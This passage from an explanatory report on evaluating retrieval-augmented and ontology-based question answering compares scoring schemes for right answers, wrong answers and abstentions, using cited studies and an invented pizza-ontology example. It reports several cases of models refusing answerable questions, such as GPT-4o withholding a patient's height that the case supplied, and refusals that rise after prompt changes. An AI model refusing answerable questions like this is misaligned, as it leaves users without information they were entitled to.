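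Half of the questions were answerable, so overall accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.3%. Precision also rose, from 30.1% to 35.9%. But the published rates imply that false refusals rose from about 8% to about 31% of the answerable questions. Whether the second prompt is better depends on how much a false refusal harms the user.

### Scoring only the decision to answer

A scorer can also ignore whether the answers are correct and check only whether the system answered when it should have. A wrong answer to an answerable question is then a true positive, because answering was the right decision. System A made the right decision on 58 answerable and 21 unanswerable questions, so its accuracy is 79%. System B made the right decision on all 70 answerable questions and none of the unanswerable ones, so its accuracy is 70%.

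Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) score refusals this way in *From Evidence to Judgment*. Their benchmark has 736 questions, each with about five retrieved documents that may be outdated, contradict one another or fail to support any answer. The documents support an answer to 608 of the questions. For the rest, the model must respond with a fixed refusal phrase. A program can therefore compute the score without anyone judging an answer, so scoring takes little work and is exactly repeatable.

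The F1 score depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. A system that answered every question in this benchmark would have an accuracy of 608/736, or 82.6%. Its recall would be 100% and its F1 score 90.5% if answering were the positive class, but if refusing were, it would have no true positives and an F1 score of zero.

Mishra and colleagues report F1 with refusal as the positive class, so a model that rarely refuses gets a low score. Four open-weight models scored at most 0.429 before training. After they were trained to write an assessment of each document before answering, all four scored at least 0.826. In the invented example, System A would have 21 true positives, 12 false positives and nine false negatives, for an F1 score of 66.7%, while System B would score zero.

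Decision-only scores don't measure the quality of the answers. A system that answered all 70 answerable questions incorrectly and abstained on the other 30 would score perfectly. Mishra and colleagues therefore report answer quality separately. One of their measures is the share of claims in a response that the documents support and that the response backs with a citation.

With a short prompt, the untrained models scored at most 0.11 on this measure for the answerable questions they answered, while the trained models scored 0.86 to 0.88. Some of that gap may come from missing citations rather than false claims. Still, each poorly supported response counts as a true negative in the refusal score, just as a well-supported answer would.

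Decision-only scoring is useful for developing the part of a system that decides whether to answer. A developer comparing two instructions about abstaining, or adjusting a confidence threshold, may want a measure that doesn't change when the model only gets better at reading ontologies. But decision-only scoring overstates the performance of a finished system if it is the only score used. System A's 79%, for example, includes eight answers that would have misled the user.

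### Wrong answers as false negatives

In the third scheme, a false negative is any answerable question that the system answered wrongly or did not answer. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) labels responses this way on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage. The test's unanswerable questions closely resemble its answerable ones.

Under these labels, the standard recall formula works unchanged. System A's recall is TP / (TP + FN) = 50 / (50 + 20), or 71.4%, which is the share of available answers that users received. This scheme suits a service that mainly retrieves information from an ontology and whose users can easily check the answers. It fits badly where wrong answers do more harm than abstentions, because System A's 20 false negatives could be any mixture of the two.

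False positives now come only from unanswerable questions, so the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of unanswerable questions that the system answered. For System A, this is 9/30, or 30%.

*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of software that looks for particular clauses in contracts, reports the same kind of rate. The software returned at least one passage for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions that had no answer in the contract, a false-positive rate of 45.4%. This rate excludes wrong passages returned for answerable questions.

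If wrong answers to answerable questions also counted as false positives, the formula would give System A 17 / (17 + 21), or 44.7%. This would include eight answerable questions in a rate that should describe only the unanswerable ones.

Precision has the opposite problem when wrong answers count as false negatives. System A gave 67 answers, of which 50 were right, but its precision is 50 / (50 + 9), or 84.7%, because the calculation leaves out its eight wrong answers to answerable questions. A reader could wrongly conclude that about 85% of its answers were right. A system that answered all 70 answerable questions, got only one right, and abstained on the other 30 questions would have a precision of 100%.

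### One set of responses, two winners

In the invented example, System A has the higher accuracy under all three schemes, and only the test without unanswerable questions favours B. With real models, the choice of scheme can decide which one comes out ahead. Sekharan and colleagues publish all five counts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered the same 10,000 questions without special training for the task:

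| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable and right | 3,937 | 4,220 |
| Answerable and wrong | 888 | 599 |
| Answerable and withheld | 165 | 171 |
| Unanswerable and withheld | 4,584 | 4,446 |
| Unanswerable and answered | 426 | 564 |

The paper reports accuracies of 85.2% for Claude and 86.7% for Gemini. Treating wrong answers as false positives would give the same accuracies, since neither a false positive nor a false negative adds to the correct total. The other figures below follow from the five counts:

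| | Wrong answer as false positive | Decision only | Wrong answer as false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Claude | 85.2% | 94.1% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 86.7% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
| Precision, Claude | 75.0% | 91.9% | 90.2% |
| Precision, Gemini | 78.4% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

Gemini has the higher accuracy if wrong answers count as errors, and Claude if only the decision to answer counts. Gemini has the higher precision if wrong answers count as false positives, and Claude if they count as false negatives. Gemini gave more right answers to answerable questions, while Claude abstained more often when the passage lacked the answer, and each scheme gives these two strengths different weights.

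These figures count a response to an answerable question as wrong unless it matched a reference answer word for word, ignoring articles, punctuation, capital letters and spacing. Sekharan and colleagues showed the non-matching answers, 888 from Claude and 599 from Gemini, to another language model along with the passages. It accepted 95.3% of Claude's and 94.0% of Gemini's as complete and supported.

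If that judge was right, few of those answers were really wrong, and decision-only scoring is more accurate on the answerable questions than the stricter schemes are. But the judge also accepted more than 90% of the answers to questions labelled unanswerable. Either many of the benchmark's labels are mistaken or the judge was lenient, and Sekharan and colleagues don't claim to know which. The comparison shows how much the labels matter, but it is weak evidence about which model is better.

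This is possible only because the paper separates false refusals from answers that didn't match. For three other models, which the researchers trained further on SQuAD 2.0, it gives only the total number of false negatives. The best of them, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had 306 false negatives and an accuracy of 94.2%. Without knowing how many of the 306 were abstentions, readers can't work out its decision-only accuracy or the share of its answers that were right. Readers can apply whichever scheme suits their purpose if a paper publishes all five counts, but combining them into four rules out some schemes.

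### Right, wrong or not attempted

Some researchers don't use positives and negatives. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether signals inside a language model can predict when its answer to a question about a supplied text will be wrong. Another language model receives the text, the question, the reference answers and the response, and labels the response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

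The instructions tell the judge to choose "not attempted" if the response doesn't engage with the question, or if it "explicitly states that an answer is not found in the context". They make no exception for contexts that do lack the answer. If the context gives the toppings of a Margherita but not its price, abstaining is the best possible response to a question about the price and a failure on a question about the toppings, yet both abstentions would get the same label.

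That is reasonable for the study's purpose, because a measure of uncertainty should separate right answers from wrong ones, and an abstention is neither. The models' prompt asked for "a brief but complete response" and didn't mention abstaining. The three labels also work well for a test with only answerable questions, where every "not attempted" is a failure to give an available answer.

If the test includes unanswerable questions, the totals for correct, incorrect and not attempted responses don't show how many questions a system responded to properly. System A would have 50 responses labelled correct, 17 incorrect and 33 not attempted. Another system could get the same totals by answering 50 answerable questions correctly and abstaining on the other 20, then abstaining on 13 of the unanswerable questions and answering the other 17. It would have responded properly to only 63 questions,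 against A's 71.

Two common summaries of these labels also rank the systems differently. Across all responses, System B has the higher share labelled correct, at 58% against 50% for System A. Among the questions that each system attempted, A has the higher share, at 74.6% (50/67) against 58% for B. This second measure is the same as the precision in *Twin Worlds*, because both divide the right answers by all the answers given.

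Recording the question's label alongside the response's label solves this problem. Three response labels and two question labels make six combinations. Five correspond closely to the five outcomes, and the sixth is an unanswerable question with a response labelled correct. That combination is useful because it shows that the judge and the person who labelled the question disagree about what the context contains, so someone can recheck the question.

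The match with the five outcomes is not quite exact, because a response that ignores the question also counts as not attempted, although it isn't an abstention. A system could therefore get credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question by changing the subject.

### Checking statements instead of answering questions

A system can also use a context to check someone else's statements. For example, a user might ask whether the ontology supports the statement that a Margherita has olives, rather than asking which toppings it has. In this task, "positive" means that the context supports the statement, and the system does not have to produce an answer of its own. A neutral verdict, between "supported" and "not supported", replaces the abstention.

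*Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) describes a system of this kind. The system gives a language model a piece of text and a statement written as a triple, such as (Václav Havel, award received, Concordia Prize). The model chooses one of three options: the text contains direct proof of the statement, the text contains some indications that the statement is true, or the statement definitely can't be inferred from the text.

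Adam and Kliegr counted only the first option as positive because they wanted high precision. They tested the system on 1,719 statements from biomedical abstracts and 1,719 altered versions, in which a program had replaced the last item of a triple with another of the same type. Llama 3 70B confirmed 764 of the genuine statements (true positives) and 107 of the altered ones (false positives), for a precision of 88% and a recall of 44%.

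The "negative" label in this test covers both altered statements that contradict the abstract and altered statements that the abstract doesn't mention. Under the open-world assumption, the first kind are false and the second are unknown. Grouping them is harmless when the goal is to find sources for statements, but it would be wrong to delete every "negative" statement from a knowledge graph as false.

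Adam and Kliegr explain that counting the middle option as positive would give fewer false negatives and more false positives. They don't measure the effect on the biomedical statements. It can be calculated, however, from their second experiment, on 1,000 pairs of sentences from a standard dataset called SNLI. For each pair, the model had to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Llama 3 70B gave these verdicts:

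| Correct verdict | Model said "entailed" | Model said "neutral" | Model said "contradicted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed (346) | 326 | 9 | 11 |
| Neutral (310) | 63 | 217 | 30 |
| Contradicted (344) | 4 | 16 | 324 |

Suppose that "entailed" is the positive class and everything else is negative. The neutral verdicts can then go into either pool, or the scorer can leave them out:

| Neutral verdicts count as | False negatives | False positives | Precision | Recall |
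|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 20 | 67 | 83.0% | 94.2% |
| Positive | 11 | 300 | 52.8% | 96.8% |
| Nothing (left out) | 11 | 67 | 83.0% | 96.7% |

Counting neutral verdicts as positive removes nine false negatives but adds 233 false positives, 217 of them pairs for which "neutral" was the correct verdict. The trade-off would probably be less lopsided on the biomedical statements, where the middle option meant weak evidence and was never the correct label. In either case, merging neutral verdicts with another class loses information. Adam and Kliegr keep all three classes in their main analysis of SNLI, which gives an accuracy of 86.7%.

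Leaving out the neutral verdicts excludes 242 of the 1,000 pairs, although it seems to combine the advantages of both. Such exclusions can make a system look better when it is only giving fewer definite answers. For example, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, had models judge statements and answer yes/no questions from a supplied text, and left "unknown" responses out of the denominator when calculating error rates.

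In their study, a false negative is a true statement that the model judged to be false. This is a definite error, unlike a false refusal, which also counts as a false negative in the question-answering schemes. The older models they tested often made this error. ChatGPT rejected 47% of the true statements but accepted only 22% of the false ones, even though both statements in each pair required the same knowledge.

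Song and colleagues then tried to reduce these errors by having the model rewrite the text and the question before answering. For the small model Mistral 7B, on 2,290 yes/no questions, false negatives fell from 487 to 166. But "unknown" responses rose from 532 to 1,378. Their published counts allow a fuller comparison:

| Mistral 7B | Before rewriting | After rewriting both |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 487 | 166 |
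| False positives | 120 | 206 |
| Unknown | 532 | 1,378 |
| Correct | 1,151 | 540 |
| False negatives, share of definite answers | 28% | 18% |
| Correct, share of definite answers | 65% | 59% |
| Correct, share of all questions | 50% | 24% |

False negatives fell, but the model also gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before, and the definite answers it still gave were less accurate. The reference answer to every question in this dataset is yes or no, so the additional "unknown" responses were mostly failures to answer rather than well-judged abstentions.

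"Positive" can have yet another meaning when a program checks a system's answers for mistakes. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026), a positive is an answer that the program flags as wrong, so a false positive is a correct answer that the program flags.

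## True answers from outside the context, and refusals caused by retrieval

None of the five statements in the pizza fragment mentions a country, so the question "Which country does the Margherita come from?" is unanswerable from it. A language model will probably say "Italy", which is true, but the question-answering schemes described so far give no credit for any answer to this question.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the ontology contains an answer but the retrieval program fails to find it. A model that then abstains has followed its instructions, but the user gets a refusal even though the ontology has the answer. To score either response, an evaluator must decide whether to compare it with the world, the whole ontology or the text the model received.

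### Is a true answer from memory an error?

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, separate two faults that often go by one name. A "factual hallucination" is a wrong answer. A "grounding violation" is an answer without support in the supplied material, whether or not it is true. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, make a similar distinction for each claim in a response, checking it against both a reference answer and the retrieved text:

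| | Retrieved text supports the claim | Retrieved text doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | Correct and grounded | "Self-knowledge" |
| **False claim** | "Noise sensitivity" | "Hallucination" |

"Italy" is self-knowledge. It is a false positive if the task was to answer from the ontology, because the user can't check it there. A model that fills gaps from memory will also give false answers when its memory is wrong. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain, lists correct answers without explicit evidence as a critical flaw, alongside fabricated answers.

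Do Rosario and colleagues measured the habit in three commercial products. They collected one document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded all the documents into each product. For 18 questions the documents turned out not to contain the answer. Each product received those questions three times, which gives 54 responses:

| Product | True answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
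| OpenAI | 6 | 6 | 42 |
| Gemini | 33 | 20 | 1 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 6 | 3 | 45 |

Counting only true answers would put Gemini far ahead. But it also gave 20 false answers, which readers could not tell from the true ones using the documents. Do Rosario and colleagues therefore penalise all 53 answers equally. Their sample is small, and they work for CustomGPT.ai. The comparison did not obviously favour their product, though, since only the other two were instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer.

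"Italy" is a success if the user just wanted to know the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Sufficient Context*. Their ideal system answers when the context is enough "when combined with the model's parametric knowledge" (what it learned in training). On standard benchmarks, the leading models of the time correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Forcing them to abstain on all of those questions would have withheld many true answers.

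A scorer who rewards true answers from outside the context also rewards some lucky guesses. Joren and colleagues found that some of those answers were to yes/no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right, and others were to ambiguous questions, where the model had to guess which meaning was intended.

Many answers draw on both the ontology fragment in the context and the model's own knowledge. For example, someone might ask whether a Margherita is suitable for a person who avoids dairy. In the fragment, a Margherita has mozzarella and mozzarella is a cheese topping, but the model must add that cheese is made from milk. The fragment alone doesn't entail the answer, but most people would call the answer well supported.

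A scorer can also set the standard for support too low. An automatic measure in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checked only that the context did not contradict the answer. A model with no context scored 0.978, higher than any system with retrieved text, because it had no context to contradict. By that standard, "A Margherita costs nine euros" is faithful to the pizza fragment because nothing in the fragment contradicts it.

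The stricter rule suits work where someone must be able to trace each answer, such as keeping clinical records or applying a company's policies. It also suits tests of the ontology itself, because answers from the model's memory would hide what the ontology lacks. For a student or a curious cook, a true answer is usually better than none, especially if the system labels it as coming from outside the context.

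### How studies have treated outside knowledge

In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* (Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played surgical patients from five written cases, and four trainee anaesthetists asked it 547 questions. Invented details were acceptable if they were medically reasonable. Two reviewers judged 543 of the responses (99.3%) appropriate. The four errors were all false refusals. In one, the model withheld the patient's height and weight, which the case supplied.

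In 79 of the appropriate responses, the model added something that the case didn't contain, such as that one patient had smoked for about 20 years or that another took 30 units of a certain insulin at night. The researchers encouraged such additions to the patients' histories because a patient who knew nothing about their own diet would seem odd. The patients were fictional, so most of these details could only be judged plausible or implausible.

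Trewren and colleagues point out that the same additions would count as fabrication in clinical work. Under that rule, only 464 of the 547 responses (84.8%) would be acceptable, so the 99.3% depends partly on how an error is defined. The lower figure doesn't predict how the model would perform in a clinic, where its developers would presumably tell it not to invent anything.

A question-answering system for Jin San Zhen, a school of acupuncture, permits outside knowledge but labels it. In *Construction and evaluation of the knowledge graph and large model question-answering system*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) built its knowledge graph from 191 clinical studies and four monographs. The first part of each answer uses only records from the graph and is labeled "High Confidence". The second part may add general medical knowledge, which is labeled as not verified by the graph. The prompt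 forbids the model to invent acupoint prescriptions, needling instructions or citations in either part.

Two experts rated the answers to 60 questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 4.75 | 4.03 |
| Graph plus labelled general knowledge | 5.00 | 4.40 |
| Language model alone | 4.05 | 4.12 |

The researchers checked whether claims were true by comparing them with the monographs, and found no false claims in the answers of either system that used the graph. A scorer who required support from the graph would instead mark everything in the second part of an answer as unsupported.

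The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears. Both experts are among the paper's authors, and all 60 questions were about diseases and treatments that the graph covers. Even if the 60 were a random sample, finding no false claims would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 5% of answers.

Yang and colleagues instead report how strongly the ontology supports each answer. After answering, the model in OA-RAG assigns one of four levels:

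- *entailed*, if the answer follows logically from what the system retrieved;
- *supported*, if it is a reasonable inference, possibly with help from the model's own knowledge, as in the dairy example;
- *related*, if the retrieved material is relevant but doesn't settle the question;
- *unrelated*, if the material has no bearing on the answer.

The test used 6,781 medical questions, with SNOMED CT as the ontology. With Qwen3.5-9B, 94.9% of the entailed answers and 82.1% of the supported ones were correct, compared with 72.1% of the rest. Entailed and supported answers together covered 39.7% of the questions.

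These figures imply that the system answered between 76% and 81% of all questions correctly. If only entailed and supported answers counted as correct, its score would be between 33% and 38%. The stricter score would be unfair here because Yang and colleagues let the model use its own knowledge on this test, but it would be the relevant one for a system that must stay within SNOMED CT.

The model assigned the levels itself, and no reasoner checked them. About 5% of the answers marked "entailed" were wrong. An answer that follows from true statements can't be wrong, so in those cases either the model misjudged the support, or the ontology or the benchmark's answer key contained an error.

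### When the ontology is wrong

The United States requires food labels to declare nine major allergens. The ninth, sesame, joined the list in 2023, as Rashtchian and Juan (2025) note in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. An ontology of food labelling from 2022 would therefore give the wrong number today. Old releases are still in use. Yang and colleagues, for example, ran their 2026 experiments with an August 2022 version of FoodOn, a food ontology.

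| Response to "How many allergens?" | Compared with the old ontology | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| "Eight" | Right | Wrong |
| "Nine" | Wrong | Right |
| "The ontology lists eight, but there are now nine" | Right, with an unsupported addition | Right |

A test of whether the model follows its source should accept "eight", because the error should be fixed by updating the ontology. A model allowed to overrule the ontology whenever its own answer differs will also overrule it when the ontology is right. But a shopper with a sesame allergy needs the answer "nine". The third response serves both purposes, and a scoring scheme should not penalise it as if it simply contradicted the ontology.

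Some researchers count following a wrong source as a failure. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models instructed to abstain answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a retrieved passage supported a wrong answer. This is a serious weakness if answers are scored against real-world facts, but not if they are scored against the context. A model that repeated the passage's answer did what a grounded system is supposed to do, and it could have avoided the error only by drawing on its memory.

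Even a carefully built source contains errors. Chen, Luo and colleagues checked a sample of 149 treatment plans in their acupuncture graph against the original publications. About 4% of the main acupoints in the graph were wrong, and the graph was missing about 5% of those in the publications. The graph had already been corrected using errors found in largely the same sample, so the rest of it may be less accurate. When a model's answer conflicts with the ontology, it is worth having a person check which is right before scoring the answer.

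### When retrieval misses the answer

The whole pizza fragment entails that a Margherita is a cheesy pizza, but the three lines that mention the Margherita don't. If the retrieval program returns only those three, every response to the cheesy-pizza question has two labels:

| Response | Compared with the retrieved lines | Compared with the whole ontology |
|---|---|---|
| "The material doesn't say" | Unanswerable and withheld | Answerable and withheld |
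| "Yes" | Unanswerable and answered | Answerable and right |
| "No" | Unanswerable and answered | Answerable and wrong |

Scoring against the retrieved lines makes the abstention correct and "yes" unsupported. Scoring against the whole ontology makes the abstention a false refusal and "yes" correct. The model can reach "yes" by filling the gap with what it knows about mozzarella. The first method measures how well the model uses the retrieved lines, while the second measures how well the complete system serves its users.

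A reasoner can assign both labels by running the entailment test twice, once on the whole ontology and once on the retrieved axioms. Because added axioms never cancel an entailment in an open world, there are only three possibilities:

- If both entail an answer, a refusal or a wrong answer is the model's failure.
- If only the whole ontology entails one, retrieval has failed.
- If neither does, the model should abstain.

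System A from the earlier example shows the effect on the scores. The ontology contains the answers to 70 of System A's 100 questions. Suppose the retrieval program found enough material for 58 of those 70. On the other 12, the model abstained on nine, answered two correctly from memory and got one wrong.

| Outcome | Compared with the retrieved text | Compared with the whole ontology |
|---|---|---|
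| Answerable and right | 48 | 50 |
| Answerable and wrong | 7 | 8 |
| Answerable and withheld | 3 | 12 |
| Unanswerable and withheld | 30 | 21 |
| Unanswerable and answered | 12 | 9 |
| **Accuracy** | **78%** | **71%** |
| **False refusals, share of answerable questions** | **5.2%** | **17.1%** |

Retrieval caused nine of the 12 false refusals. A developer who saw only the right-hand column might tell the model to abstain less, which would turn those nine refusals into guesses. Improving the retrieval program would let the model answer those questions from the ontology.

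This analysis is possible only if the system stores the retrieved text with each response. Do Rosario and colleagues did the analysis for products that made this text available. They attributed a failure to retrieval if the answer was absent from the retrieved text, and to the model if the answer was present but unused. In pilot runs, a third of the failures of their company's product were refusals even though the retrieved text contained the answer, which an overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

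Ru and colleagues use two rates for the same purpose. *Claim recall* is the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, and *context utilization* is the share of those retrieved claims that appear in the response. If retrieval finds the line about mozzarella but not the one about tomato, and the model answers "mozzarella", claim recall is 50% and context utilization is 100%.

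Yang and colleagues found that retrieval was the main bottleneck in OA-RAG. Their test questions came from three ontologies, so they could trace the material each answer required. The system retrieved all of the required material for 61.7% of the multiple-choice questions but only 23.6% of the open ones, which offered no answer options to search for. When it did retrieve the required material, the system usually cited it.

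One test of OA-RAG shows that retrieval can cause many refusals. Some of the ontologies' axioms were moved into written definitions, which reasoners ignore. On 200 open questions about the Gene Ontology, OA-RAG with Qwen then gave no answer to 62.5%, mainly because its exact queries rarely found a correct concept. A simpler agent that searched the text answered 42% correctly, compared with 22% for OA-RAG, which shows that much of the information could still be found.

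A system can also search again before it refuses. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one component compares the retrieved text with the question and lists what is missing. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches for "rashes" and finds the record. The context for scoring such a system is everything it retrieved, including in later searches.

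### Judging whether the context is sufficient

A reasoner can't determine whether comments, definitions or ordinary documents contain an answer. For these, Joren and colleagues say a question has *sufficient context* if the information in the context supports a plausible answer. The judge needs no reference answer, and the answer in the context may be false. For example, the fact that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient to name the country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. This standard is looser than entailment, because the train journey makes France almost certain but doesn't prove it.

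Of 115 difficult examples labelled by hand, 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition of sufficient context and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the text matched 81%.

The labels make it possible to separate justified abstentions from false refusals. These are results for three models from 2024:

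| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

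Claude abstained on 35 of the 115 questions. A scorer who assumed that every question was answerable would count 35 false refusals, but only seven of those 35 questions had sufficient context. The assumption is risky even with established benchmarks. In a sample from the answerable part of MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the automatic judge labeled 55.4% of the questions as lacking sufficient context.

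The table also shows that, with insufficient context, GPT-4o's error rate was 15.4% if only false answers count as errors and 38.5% if true answers from memory count too.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) argue in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that whether a text is sufficient to answer a question depends on the question and the text, not on the model reading them. One can therefore judge sufficiency before the model answers, but relevance is a poor guide to it. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of a question's words appeared in the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. This fell to 57.3% (chance is 50%) when the unanswerable questions were about the passage.

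Their own method checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. Across six datasets, it ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. That is good enough to help a system decide when to search again, but a scorer who used it to attribute errors to retrieval or to the model would still need to check a sample by hand.

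A yes/no label for sufficiency also fails when the context covers only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions for which a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. If a model with the pizza fragment is asked what toppings a Margherita has and how much it costs, it should list the toppings and say that the price is missing. The scorer must label the two parts separately to record both the right answer and the correct abstention.

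## Judging correctness and abstention in free text

All the counts so far depend on a judge first marking each response as right, wrong or withheld. Real responses are often whole paragraphs, and some don't fit any of the three labels. A model asked what a Margherita costs might reply, "The ontology doesn't give a price, but a Margherita usually costs about nine euros." This reply combines an abstention with an unsupported answer.

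The judge can be anything from a string-matching program to a panel of experts. Different judges need different inputs and make different mistakes, so the choice of judge can change a score as much as the choice of scoring formula.

### Matching words and identifiers

*Exact match*, the test that Sekharan and colleagues used, accepts a response only if its wording matches a reference answer. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it rejects correct answers that use other words.

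A program can also detect abstentions by exact match if their wording is fixed. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model to put the words "I don't know" inside a special marker and then explain what was missing. A rule can find the marker without interpreting the explanation. But it misses abstentions that are worded differently, so the method suits models that reliably follow the format.

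Exact match works better on identifiers than on prose. Every named class in an ontology has an identifier, and a system that returns the one for mozzarella can't lose marks for phrasing. Thomas, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid RAG and rule-based reasoning framework for technical document analysis*, compute exact match by comparing the identifiers of the rules a system retrieves with those of the rules it should have found. The system passes if it retrieves all the expected rules, even if it also retrieves others, so the test is less strict than a true exact match.

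*Keyword scoring* looks for particular words anywhere in a response. Thomas and colleagues used it to compare three systems on 100 questions about the rules in 13 technical documents. Each question had a list of expected keywords and a list of forbidden ones, which should appear only if the system had used the wrong material or made something up. For a question about engine temperature, for example, "blood pressure" was forbidden. A response was correct if it contained at least one expected keyword and no forbidden one. If the question was unanswerable, the system had to refuse to answer.

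Suppose the expected keywords for the toppings question are "mozzarella" and "tomato", and the forbidden ones are "ham" and "olives". The accepted answer for exact match is "mozzarella and tomato".

| Response | Exact match | Keywords | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mozzarella and tomato" | Right | Right | Right |
| "Tomato, with mozzarella on top" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Mozzarella" | Wrong | Right | Incomplete |
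| "Mozzarella and pineapple" | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Mozzarella and tomato. The ontology doesn't mention ham" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Nobody can list every wrong topping, so some invented ones will always go undetected. The last row shows the opposite mistake. Thomas and colleagues' first pass counted several correct answers as hallucinations because the answers named a rule to explain why it didn't apply. The researchers changed the program to ignore a forbidden keyword directly after a phrase such as "does not require", but this works only for phrases that someone has thought of.

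Ten of the 100 questions asked about a value exactly at a threshold. For example, a rule might call for a reorder when stock falls below 10 units, and the question might ask what happens at exactly 10. "A reorder is required" and "no reorder is required" contain nearly the same words. Thomas and colleagues decided that such questions couldn't be scored fairly by keywords, so they left them out of the score and tested threshold cases in a separate experiment using rule identifiers.

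On the other 90 questions, the rule-based system got 69 right and a simple retrieval system got 70. The exclusion was reasonable, but a system that checks numbers exactly should do best on the excluded questions, so the near tie doesn't show that the two systems are equally good.

The same language model without any documents got 24 right. It also had the fewest hallucinations, one in 100 responses compared with six for each of the others. This is probably because the forbidden lists consisted partly of words from the wrong documents. A model that has seen no documents is unlikely to use those words, even if it invents a lot else.

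### Similarity between texts

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. The program that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. To compare a response with a reference answer, a scorer treats their embeddings, a and b, as vectors and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1, or 100%, if the vectors point in the same direction, and falls as they diverge. It gives credit to paraphrases that exact match would reject, but it measures only resemblance and does not classify an answer as right, wrong or withheld.

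*Beyond Statistical Parroting* (Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, 2025) used cosine similarity to score OntoTruth, an experiment that tested whether models answer questions about pizza better with the full 100-class Pizza Ontology in the prompt. The researchers wrote 60 questions, and two annotators answered each one independently. Nine questions were flawed, which left 51.

The annotators' agreement was 48% when measured by similarity and 76% when GPT-4o read the ontology, the question and both answers and judged whether the answers agreed. Babaei Giglou and colleagues preferred the higher figure, explaining that similarity often misses agreement between long or technical answers. They still used similarity to score the models. GPT-4o also combined each pair of annotators' answers into a reference answer, which the researchers checked.

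For the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, mean similarity to the reference answers rose from 45.7% with the question alone to 60.3% with the ontology. The paper describes such rises as gains in accuracy and evidence of fewer hallucinations, but similarity scores can't establish either.

The figures 45.7% and 60.3% are each an average of 51 similarity scores, not the share of questions answered correctly. Out of 51 questions, 23 right answers would be 45.1% and 24 would be 47.1%, while 30 would be 58.8% and 31 would be 60.8%, so no whole number of right answers gives either figure.

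To convert the averages into counts, we would need to know how closely right and wrong answers typically resemble the references. If right answers averaged 80% and wrong ones 40%, the share of right answers would have risen from 14% to 51%. If the averages were 70% and 30%, it would have risen from 39% to 76%. The share might not have risen at all if the ontology only led the model to phrase its answers more like the references.

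Wrong answers probably got a fair amount of credit for being on the right topic, such as pizza. Given only the question, the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 39.7%, only six points below the one with 72 billion.

Similarity is an even poorer guide to hallucinations. "Mozzarella and ham" is probably closer to the reference answer "mozzarella and tomato" than "the ontology doesn't say" is, so an invented topping can score higher than an abstention. Counting hallucinations would require checking each response's claims against the ontology. The experiment also had no category of questions with missing answers, which are the most likely to expose invented answers.

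The ontology may well have helped. For Qwen2.5-72B, similarity rose most on questions about relations, such as which pizzas have both onion and pepper toppings, where it went from 37.6% to 65.1%. Having a person or a suitable program mark the same answers right or wrong would show how large the improvement was.

### Language models with a rubric

A language model acting as judge receives the question, the response, usually a reference answer, and a *rubric* (instructions that define the labels). It returns a label or a score. The judge can recognise paraphrases and explanations that keyword matching gets wrong, but its verdict depends on how the rubric treats unclear cases.

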